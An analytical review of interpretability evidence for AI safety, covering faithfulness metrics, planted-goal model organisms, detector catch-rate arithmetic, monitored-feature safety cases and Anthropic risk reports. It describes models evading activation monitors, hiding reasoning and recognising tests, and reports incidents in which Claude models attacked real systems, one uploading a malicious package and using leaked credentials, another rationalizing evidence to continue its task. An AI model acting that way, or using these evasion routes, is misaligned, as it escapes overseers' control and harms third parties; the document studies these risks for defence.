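The two sides disagree most about whether success on a task with a known answer is evidence about a case without one. Natural language autoencoders have been used in both situations. In Anthropic's auditing game, the researchers had planted the motivation themselves, so they knew whether each guess was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found signs that it sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Nobody had planted that belief, so the researchers had no answer to check against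 and looked for support from other methods.

Suppose a method finds 95% of planted goals, and researchers want to know whether it would find a goal that a model had developed by itself. Let q be the probability that this goal resembles the planted ones in whatever way makes the method work, and let r be the method's success rate if it doesn't. The chance of finding the goal is

0.95q + r(1 − q)

If q is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the chance is about 53%. Testing another thousand goals planted in the same way would make the 95% figure more certain, but the researchers would learn nothing about q or r.

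Google DeepMind recognizes this danger. It gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do extremely well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could differ from the real goal, and to change the task when it no longer tracks that goal. When the available proxy tasks are very poor, it usually recommends waiting for more capable models. But it considers experiments on today's models one of the best ways to predict which methods will work on future ones.

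Supporters of full understanding can reply that researchers who know why a method works can also tell when it will stop working. Someone who knew that the lie detector responded to admissions would not trust it to catch a model that makes none. This is an advantage, but researchers also have to test claims about mechanisms, and they can test them only on cases they can examine. A circuit confirmed on one set of prompts may not be the one the model uses in an unfamiliar situation.

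A method's success on planted goals is therefore some evidence that it would work on natural ones, but the strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two are. Researchers could learn more about this by planting goals through several kinds of training. If the same methods did best each time, that would support the pragmatic approach. If the ranking changed with the kind of training, success on any one kind would be weak evidence about natural goals.

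Some answers also become known later, when investigators find the training data behind a behaviour or when a model misbehaves in public. Pragmatists would have a strong case if the methods that did best on proxy tasks also gave the right answers in these cases. For evaluation awareness, researchers could compare how often a model misbehaves under steering with how often it later misbehaves in comparable real-world situations.

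The most persuasive evidence for the ambitious side would come from using an account of a mechanism to predict where a well-tested probe or steering direction will fail, or to expose a hidden behaviour that simpler methods missed. Google DeepMind once made a related prediction, that classifiers built from interpretable autoencoder units would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. If researchers keep improving their reconstructions of networks without making successful predictions of this kind, the case for ambitious work will weaken.

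## Why the field has not agreed on a standard

Researchers have tested the faithfulness of heat maps, attention weights, rationales, circuits and chains of thought, and in every case their tests have given conflicting results. This may be because researchers mean different things by faithfulness, or because some of the tests are inaccurate. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue instead that researchers share a general idea of faithfulness, but that this idea leaves open choices that depend on what an explanation is for.

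### Three tests with three winners

Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which a different explanation scores best on each of three tests. A model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The infidelity test compares each feature's attribution with the effect of removing that feature and averages the squared errors. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests treat the two features with the highest attributions as a rationale.

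| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the effects of removing single features. But features 1 and 2 on their own give a score of only 1, so the attributions do badly on sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, so it lowers the score the most, and the explanation that ranks features 3 and 4 highest scores best on comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not erratic, and every test computes its result correctly.

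### Eight tests in one formula

To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in the form

F(e) = A [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and ν determines which comparisons ω the tester makes between the original input and altered versions of it. The assessment rule ℓ turns the model's response in each comparison into a number, usually higher if the response favours the explanation. The aggregation rule A combines these numbers into a single score. Comprehensiveness uses only one comparison, between the full text and the text without the rationale. Its ℓ is the fall in the model's score, and A has nothing to combine.

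| Claim | Test | Comparison | Favourable result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions track changes in the score | Infidelity | input with random changes | predicted change matches actual change | average |
| | Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | larger attributions go with larger falls | correlation |
| The output depends on the named features | Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | score falls | none needed |
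| | Area over the perturbation curve | top features altered in steps | score falls quickly | average |
| | Prediction gap, important features | noise added to top features | score changes in either direction | average |
| The named features are enough | Sufficiency | rationale alone | score stays high | none needed |
| | Insertion | top pixels restored to a blurred image in steps | score recovers quickly | average |
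| | Prediction gap, unimportant features | noise added to the other features | score barely changes | average |

Even tests of the same claim can conflict. Suppose altering the top-ranked word of a review raises the model's score from 0.6 to 0.9. The area over the perturbation curve measures how far the score falls, so this change counts as −0.3, while under the prediction gap, which measures the size of the change in either direction, it counts as 0.3.

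### Concept, specification or measurement

Social scientists distinguish several reasons why two measures of the same thing might give different results. Two researchers measuring poverty may disagree about the concept, such as whether poverty is a lack of money or exclusion from ordinary life. They may agree that it is a lack of money but draw the line at different incomes. Or they may agree on the line and get different figures because their surveys contain errors.

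Shanklin and colleagues think the eight tests differ in specification. They see no conflict over the concept, because every test checks a claim about the model against the same kind of evidence, the scores the model gives to original and altered inputs. They also reject measurement error as the main cause of the disagreement, because the tests define different quantities. For example, knowing exactly how far the score falls when a rationale is removed would not show whether the rationale is enough on its own.

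They also argue, without relying on the formula, that attributions and rationales don't come with a definite claim that could be accurate or inaccurate. A rationale might mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, or that those words are enough to support it. A list of attributions might predict the effect of changing each feature, rank the features, or just pick out the top few. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't specify which of these claims has to be true.

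This is convincing for the eight tests, but the agreement over the concept is partly a result of which tests were chosen. The formula covers only attributions and rationales for single predictions, and only tests that judge a fixed model by its scores. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and activation patching, which changes the model's internal state. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that a rival concept could require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation. Many researchers who study circuits want something close to that, so the wider field disagrees about the concept.

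| Dispute | Question | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency or comprehensiveness | Are the named words enough, or does the output need them? | specification |
| Integrated gradients or plain gradients | Should a score divide up a total change or describe a small one? | specification |
| Implementation invariance or circuit analysis | Must an explanation match internal steps or only outputs? | concept |
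| Chain of thought | Must the text disclose influences, affect the answer or help an observer? | concept |
| Randomizing the weights | How can a tester compare maps without rewarding noise? | measurement |
| Deleting words | Did the score fall because evidence is missing or because the text looks unfamiliar? | measurement |

No experiment can settle whether an explanation ought to match a model's internal steps, although better experiments have already reduced the problems with noisy maps and unfamiliar texts.

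### How a purpose narrows the choice

The right specification can depend on who will use the explanation. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know what to change to reduce the risk of heart disease. Every factor the explanation lists should be correct, because acting on a false one would achieve nothing. A scientist searching a model for new protein interactions may accept some false results, which expert knowledge can rule out, rather than miss a discovery.

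Shanklin and colleagues examined a case where the law states part of an explanation's purpose. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this law, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. A bank that blamed low income for a refusal based on a postcode would break this rule. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants improve their records or correct errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement still applies.

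Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons a lender gives for denying credit. Their method groups related data into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses a version of the Shapley value to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the denial notice names those with the largest shares.

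The law and its purposes favour a reference close to the borderline. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the regulation's example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. An applicant who wants to improve also needs to know where she fell short of that score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but its published illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every measure.

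Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't determine how it should treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently of everything else. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice that gives the applicant two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

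Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately can miss a pair with a larger combined effect. It would put credit history and credit use first, but correcting both lowers the risk score by only 4, whereas correcting late payments and enquiries lowers it by 5.5. The ranking also fails when either of two factors is enough for a penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place.

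Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking has to justify it, but offer no rule to replace it. They also leave the choice of assessment and aggregation rules to future work. So they have justified only part of a test, even for a decision with detailed regulations.

### What readers take an explanation to claim

When an explanation doesn't state its claim, readers assume one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) studied systems that pair a selector with a predictor in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" because it doesn't account for what readers assume.

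In one example, a reviewer enjoys a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. One model, the selector, chooses words from the review, and a second, the predictor, classifies the review from those words alone. The selector wrongly treats the review as negative because it contains the word "Iran". But it has learned to imitate human rationales, which wouldn't cite that word, so it passes on only "disappointed". This rationale is faithful by the usual standard, since the predictor received nothing else. A reader would conclude that the system had misinterpreted "disappointed", although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the prediction.

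Jacovi and Goldberg therefore required that an explanation describe causes accurately and that the model behave as people naturally infer from it. For instance, readers may take highlighted words as a summary on which the model based its decision, or as evidence for a decision it had already made from the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg designed a system to suit the second reading. It predicts from the full text, then selects words and checks that the same predictor reaches the same decision from them. This guarantees that the words support the decision, but the check could still miss the role of "Iran" if "disappointed" alone also led to a negative prediction.

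Some researchers did not want to reward explanations for being plausible. They thought a reader should first understand the model's steps correctly and then decide whether those steps are convincing. Shanklin and colleagues agree that a test needs a definite claim, but they ask what justifies attributing that claim to the explanation. Asking this seems safer, because two readers can make different assumptions about the same highlighted words.

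### No correct answers to check against

Researchers could choose between tests more easily if they knew the correct explanation of a large network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried to create correct saliency maps using artificial images. They succeeded only for very simple models, and the results did not resemble those for more complex ones. They therefore borrowed methods from psychological testing to test whether measures of faithfulness were at least consistent, since a measure must be consistent to be valid, even though consistency does not prove validity.

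In one study, researchers trained a network to classify small photographs and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector. They used two measures, which ranked the methods in opposite orders. One altered each method's highest-ranked pixels first and rated the method better the faster the network's score fell. The other altered the lowest-ranked pixels first and rated the method better the slower the score fell. The edge detector, which does not use the network, was among the best on the second measure.

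Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order on different images. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. This low agreement is weaker evidence against the measures than the reversed rankings are, because a method may be more faithful on some images than on others. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and one dataset, and they presented the study as an illustration of what can go wrong.

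If Shanklin and colleagues are right, some of this conflict is to be expected, since different measures test different claims. But some of it looks like measurement error. For example, replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the contrast without removing the edge.

The lack of correct answers cannot fully explain the disagreement either. In the example with four features, everyone can know exactly how the model behaves, yet the tests still produce different winners. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* repeats the common advice to report several measures along with their disagreements. Following this advice makes it harder to publish only the most flattering result, but a user still doesn't know which result to act on.

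### Separate communities

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) attribute confusion over the term "mechanistic" interpretability to a social divide within interpretability research. In its narrowest technical sense, the term requires a causal claim, while in a broader one it includes any study of a model's internals. It also refers to a cultural movement that grew up in parallel with an older community of language researchers, and sometimes to the whole field.

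Researchers define and name their criteria differently, which makes results harder to compare. Wang and colleagues' measure of a circuit's faithfulness was close to sufficiency alone, while other researchers call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient. Subhash and colleagues also found that what one paper calls "robustness" another may call "stability" or even "fidelity".

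A shared vocabulary would prevent some misunderstandings, but several of the hardest disputes, such as those over attention weights and patching along directions, were between researchers in the same community.

### Proposals for common standards

Lee and colleagues propose three requirements for claims about models. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, including on data unlike the examples that first suggested it. And it should predict what the model will do in new situations. They rated four families of methods:

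| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their output on concepts chosen by experts | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

One of their examples is a model that must choose a gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that promotes the masculine form could be responding to "doctor", which would suggest bias, or to "man", which would not. Both interpretations fit the data perfectly, but a sentence about a female doctor could distinguish them, because the neuron should activate only if it responds to "doctor".

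The requirements are sensible, but the ratings are judgements about whole families of methods, and some of the ratings are debatable. Researchers have stated and refuted specific claims about attention weights, so at least those claims were falsifiable.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the community to develop shared guidelines for auditing. In their main example, two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about how trained networks performed group operations, a kind of generalized multiplication. A third found that both were partly right but not comparable, because they had used different methods. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms, link each claim to the evidence it depends on, and gradually turn good practice into guidelines.

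Following a reasonable guideline can mean taking a side in an open dispute. In an imaginary audit of a model that detects heart attacks, Lan and colleagues reject a study because it measured success by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use logit differences instead, several supposedly important components have little effect. But in their dispute with Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues had criticized the use of logit differences. An auditor who always preferred logit differences would be siding against Wu and colleagues without answering their criticism.

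Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, offer the most detailed scheme, with five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation account for? | loss recovered |
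| Stability | Does the finding survive changes of random seed, settings or wording? | agreement between runs |
| Causal validity | Are the named components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | performance lost after ablation |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | improvement in predicting the model |

Researchers would define the behaviour in advance, compare the method with simple baselines, and report all five dimensions along with any failures. This would expose some misleading results. For example, in the network with two copies of a signal, a circuit containing only one copy would score perfectly on sufficiency but zero on necessity.

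The scheme still leaves choices open. It measures specificity by dividing a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of controls. If the effect is 3 on the target and 1 on each of two controls, specificity is 3/5, or 0.6. With ten such controls, the same component's specificity is 3/13, or about 0.23. The scheme also gives "completeness" yet another meaning and places sufficiency under causal validity instead of faithfulness.

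Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not the only correct ones, that thresholds may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies. They still expect a strong method to do well on all five. Shanklin and colleagues' argument suggests that the requirements should depend more on how the explanation is used, so they might differ for the patient and the scientist.

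### The case against standardizing now

Lan and colleagues discuss several objections to common standards. One is that a method that steers a model well needs no further audit, because practical success is enough. They reply that researchers still have to define "well" and check that their benchmark resembles real use. Another objection is that formal rules would discourage unusual methods. They want only minimal guidelines, open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can make work seem more rigorous than it is.

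Critics also say the field is too young and changes too quickly to set a standard. Lan and colleagues answer that broad techniques such as activation patching are likely to last, and that standards will be harder to introduce once the literature has grown. This is a good reason to start collecting replications and criticisms, but a weaker reason to require particular scores. If the field had adopted the 2018 randomization test as a ranking of saliency methods, it would have rewarded noisy maps for years before researchers found the flaw.

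A reporting rule would be less risky than a required score. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that researchers state which comparisons, assessment and aggregation they used, and why. Such a statement for the indirect-object circuit would have alerted readers to the choices that Miller and colleagues later found could change the score.

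## What safety cases ask of interpretability evidence

If the right test of an explanation depends on its purpose, safety cases should make the test easier to choose, because the developer has to state what each piece of evidence is meant to support. Interpretability can already support some of the claims developers want to make, but not the most reassuring one.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

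*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack". Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

For example, a developer might run a deception detector on 10,000 of a model's conversations and get no alarms. Those readings are the evidence, and the claim might be that the model deceived nobody in those conversations. To connect the two, the developer has to argue that the detector responds whenever the model deceives someone. If it responds only to explicit admissions, the readings are still accurate, but the claim doesn't follow from them. Disputes about faithfulness are mostly about this argument.

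Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants can often argue from the design because they know what each part is supposed to do, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues therefore list seven families of evidence that developers can combine. These include mechanistic evidence, which concerns a model's internal workings, as well as test results, expert judgement, formal methods and data from actual use.

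### Three claims about what happens inside a model

Suppose a company's AI coding agent adds code with a security hole. Investigators could make three claims about what happened inside the agent, and each needs a different kind of faithfulness.

| Claim | What the evidence has to show | Main way to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the model represented the code as insecure | a reading of the activations that is accurate in this case | the reading reflects something else, such as the style of the code |
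| Cause: that representation led the model to add the hole | changing the representation changes the code, by a route the model normally uses | the change works by an unusual route, or a second cause hides the effect |
| Absence: no process in the model would lead it to add holes on purpose | a search that would have found any such process | the search missed one |

An explanation can be very incomplete and still support the claim of presence. Investigators don't need to know how the agent plans its work if they have interpreted this one representation correctly. But a model may contain information that it doesn't use, so presence alone doesn't show why the agent wrote the code.

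To test whether the representation causes the agent to write insecure code, investigators can suppress the representation and see whether the agent then writes secure code. This test can miss a real cause if a second mechanism would still produce the vulnerability.

Absence is the hardest claim to support because one counterexample refutes it, however many favourable examples there are. The investigators would have to rule out mechanisms that nobody has identified, on inputs that nobody has tried. An explanation that accounts for almost everything the agent does is not enough, because it could fail on the one input in a million where a hidden trigger makes the agent add a hole. A test on 10,000 random inputs would have only about a 1% chance of including even one such input.

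Developers usually make a weaker claim, that a dangerous process is unlikely. They then need to know how often their methods would find such a process if it existed.

### How much a silent detector lowers the risk

Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Let c be the detector's catch rate, the probability that it raises an alarm for a misaligned model, and f its false-alarm rate, the probability that it raises one for a model that is not misaligned. If the detector stays silent, the remaining risk is

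p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p at 5% and f at 2%, the results are:

| Catch rate | Risk after silence | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 70% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 57% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 21% |
| 2% | 5% | 5% |

If a detector that catches 90% of misaligned models doesn't flag a model, the risk that the model is misaligned falls about tenfold. If the detector catches only half of misaligned models, the risk falls by about half. A detector that flags 2% of misaligned models and 2% of aligned ones provides no evidence about whether a model is misaligned.

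Even when the catch rate is only 50%, an alarm is informative because it raises the estimated risk from 5% to 57%. This supports Google DeepMind's preference for using interpretability to investigate particular incidents instead of trying to prove that a model never schemes.

The false-alarm rate hardly affects how much the absence of an alarm lowers the estimated risk. Even if a detector had a 50% catch rate and no false alarms, a risk of about 2.6% would remain when it raised no alarm. Developers can measure false alarms on ordinary models, which are plentiful, but they need misaligned models to measure the catch rate.

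Adding a second detector helps only if it catches models that the first one misses. If two detectors each catch 50% and their errors are independent, the remaining risk when neither flags a model is about 1.4%. If they always miss the same models, the second adds almost nothing.

### Why the catch rate may not transfer

Developers can't collect a large sample of models that became misaligned on their own, so they build "model organisms", which are models trained to have a hidden goal or other defect. If a detector catches 18 of 20 such models, its estimated catch rate is 90%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. At the lower end of that interval, the risk remaining after the detector flags nothing would be 1.7%, instead of 0.5% at a 90% catch rate.

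More model organisms would narrow that interval, but they would not show how often the detector catches misalignment that develops naturally.

Detectors will probably catch a smaller share of natural defects than of planted ones, for several reasons. Researchers can only plant defects they have thought of. They often do so with a little extra training, whereas a natural goal could develop gradually and become mixed up with the model's ordinary abilities. If they chose the detector because it worked on their model organisms, its score on those models will be too high. A separate team could reduce this last problem by building new model organisms with a different method and not using them to choose the detector.

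Developers can make the problem worse by fixing or discarding every model that sets off the detector, because any misaligned models that remain will be ones it cannot catch.

### A safety case built on monitored features

Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) presents hypothetical arguments for the safety of more dangerous models, those at the ASL-4 level of the company's safety policy. Such models might help people cause catastrophes, survive and copy themselves without human help, or do AI research on their own. They might also deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring meant to keep them safe. One of the sketches relies on interpretability.

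Its central claim is that the model cannot sabotage the organization that uses it, or undermine human oversight, without setting off a monitor on its internal activations. The developer would support this claim in several steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders or similar methods to find features (units that seem to represent a concept) for deception, harmful intent and malicious planning.
2. Ablate those features in deliberately misaligned models. If the sabotage stops, treat the features as necessary for it.
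3. Monitor the features whenever anyone uses the model. Some are of such high concern that the developer would withdraw the model if they activated more than a handful of times.
4. Strengthen or weaken features related to being tested, and see whether the model behaves differently when it treats a situation as real.
5. Have one team train a model to misbehave in a particular context while avoiding detection, and see whether the monitoring methods catch it.

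The argument also depends on the model being unable to hide from the monitor by controlling its activations. Grosse thought hiding this way would take implausible abilities unless training rewarded the model for it, but noted that a real safety case would have to justify that assumption. Developers would therefore have to avoid training the model against the features the monitor uses. They could also test the assumption, for instance by asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as little as possible.

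Grosse did not think that any of the sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

### Does ablation show that a feature is necessary?

Critics of the interpretability sketch objected to inferring necessity from ablation. If ablating a feature stops sabotage in all 30 model organisms, this shows only that the feature was necessary in those models and in the situations the researchers tried. But the safety claim covers every way a different model could commit sabotage. That model might use a combination of features that the autoencoder failed to find, or a process that doesn't correspond to features. More capable models will probably have more ways to commit sabotage, so the evidence could become weaker as models become more dangerous.

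Ablating the feature can also stop sabotage simply because the feature supports planning in general, and the model can't carry out any long task without it. The feature would then be necessary for sabotage but useless for detecting it, because it would also activate during harmless work.

One defender of the approach said the evidence would be convincing if the feature were necessary for every act of sabotage in a varied and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers found it without much fitting to those acts. The defender would then be more than 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming model. In the example above, a catch rate of 80% would lower the risk from 5% to about 1.1%, a large improvement but far from proof that the model isn't scheming.

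The same defender doubted that researchers would find such a feature and worried that it might raise too many false alarms. Model organisms might also cooperate to deceive the researchers by routing all their sabotage through one feature, leaving other routes unmonitored. This seems hard for models at that level, but the defender thought the possibility needed a separate test.

### Finding features that almost never activate

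A high-concern feature has to be rare, since the developer would withdraw the model if the feature activated more than a few times. Rare features are hard to find because a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active on some of its training data. If a feature activates once in 10 billion tokens of ordinary use, a training set of a billion tokens has at most about a 10% chance of containing an example. Automated methods for describing features also need examples.

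Researchers could look for the feature in unusual data instead:

- They could train the autoencoder on the model as it was before safety training and hope that the same features remain afterwards.
- They could have the model process transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not produce itself.
- They could instruct the model to behave badly, although a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic.
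- They could alter the model's activations to make it misbehave.

In each case, they would still need evidence that the feature also activates when the model itself decides to cause harm, because reading about a plot and taking part in one may not activate the same features.

Features of medium concern are easier to study because they are acceptable in some contexts. For example, a model may lie acceptably when it plays a dishonest car salesman. Researchers could learn a deception feature from such harmless cases, then test whether it also activates when the model vouches for code after hiding a security hole in it.

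Grosse acknowledged that reliable high-concern features are hard to identify, and that features may not cleanly separate harmful contexts from harmless ones. A developer could try combining features, for example by raising an alarm when a feature for a harmful plan is active but one for fictional characters is not. This would reduce false alarms, but a model that represented its plan as fiction might escape detection.

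### The 2025 pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was Anthropic's first full attempt at this kind of argument for a real model, Claude Opus 4. They called it a risk report instead of a safety case because it described the existing level of risk and did not argue that the risk met a target set in advance. The analysis took six months and required information from hundreds of people (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*).

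In the report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic did not use interpretability tools "in any significant way" and based its conclusion on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or traces of its actions on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

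Much of the evidence was behavioural, but some came from the model's written reasoning. In one test, Anthropic gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. When the model reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. But Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4's written reasoning often omitted important influences on its behaviour, and that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. Internal miscommunications about this training emerged only when METR asked about it, and Anthropic changed its practice for later models.

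Omissions from Opus 4's written reasoning do not refute Anthropic's argument. To fake its poor performance at hiding things, the model would have had to recognize the tests and decide to appear careless without writing any of this down. Anthropic considered that very unlikely given the model's other limitations. But the argument assumes that the model can do little without written reasoning, so it weakens as models improve.

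Anthropic tested its audit methods in two exercises with model organisms, and the methods found the planted problem both times. Anthropic called this initial evidence that the audit could detect such behaviour. Two successes are weak evidence, though, because methods that catch only half of planted problems would have a one in four chance of finding both.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report within Anthropic, and METR reviewed it from outside. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). According to Bowman and colleagues, both teams also saw evidence that was not in the report. Both accepted the report's assessment of the risk, though they doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

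Anthropic expected interpretability to matter more in future, particularly for ruling out that a model was deliberately undermining its evaluations, the possibility that behavioural tests are least able to exclude.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers much more capable models, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic adds that understanding a computation this fully might require interpretability tools that do not exist yet, and that a misaligned computation need not be observable.

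By this definition, a claim that a model is not misaligned is a claim about the absence of an internal process. Anthropic claims that unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" if it is severe and pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a broad range of inputs. It gives four reasons:

- Earlier Claude models suggest that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
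- The particular training of these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The assessment of the finished models makes it unlikely.

None of the four reasons is enough on its own to support the conclusion. Together they could justify it, but only if they don't all fail in the same circumstances. For instance, a model that could recognize tests and behave well in them might make its own assessment misleading, and earlier models with the same ability might have misled Anthropic too.

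Evidence from natural language autoencoders, which put a model's activations into words, bears on this possibility, and Mowshowitz found it somewhat reassuring. But Anthropic's claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities relies mainly on tests of what they can do, with the autoencoder evidence in support. In these tests, the models perform poorly at reasoning without writing, leaving things out of the chain of thought, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and be aware of evaluations more often, than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, it also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities were false.

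Anthropic argues that awareness of being evaluated only partially undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that this awareness would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. The objection is strong because the catch rate is the share of misaligned models that an assessment detects, and those models have the most reason to behave differently in tests. Finding that aligned models behave the same way whether or not they recognize a test would not establish that rate.

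Anthropic concluded from its claims that the risk was very low, then raised its rating to "low" because of uncertainty. The adjustment is sensible, but readers can't tell how much of it reflects doubts about the internal evidence.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not independently test its readings of the models' activations. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

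### Explaining real incidents

After an incident, investigators know what the model did and need to find out why. They therefore need claims about what was present in the model and what caused its behavior more than claims about what was absent. Anthropic investigated several incidents in 2026 in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A faulty setup had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they had no internet access.

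In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' chains of thought. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated.

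Anthropic tested that explanation in several ways:

- It edited the transcript to make the environment look more real and ran the model again from that point. The model more often acknowledged possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous.
- It showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model. They were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack.
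- It asked the model about possible harm afterwards. The model admitted more when told that no outside observer would see its answers.
- It analysed the model's activations. These analyses "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than it.

The internal evidence thus supported a claim of presence, which the other experiments partly checked. Anthropic did not need the internal evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly, because the model's actions and the rerun experiments were enough. In another incident, similar analyses weakly suggested that an internal research model had rationalized the evidence so that it could continue its task.

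Reliable internal evidence would have been more useful during the attack. Anthropic found that a chain-of-thought monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, would have stopped the attack.

Anthropic also admitted that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. This is rare direct evidence of how often audits catch problems that nobody planted. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

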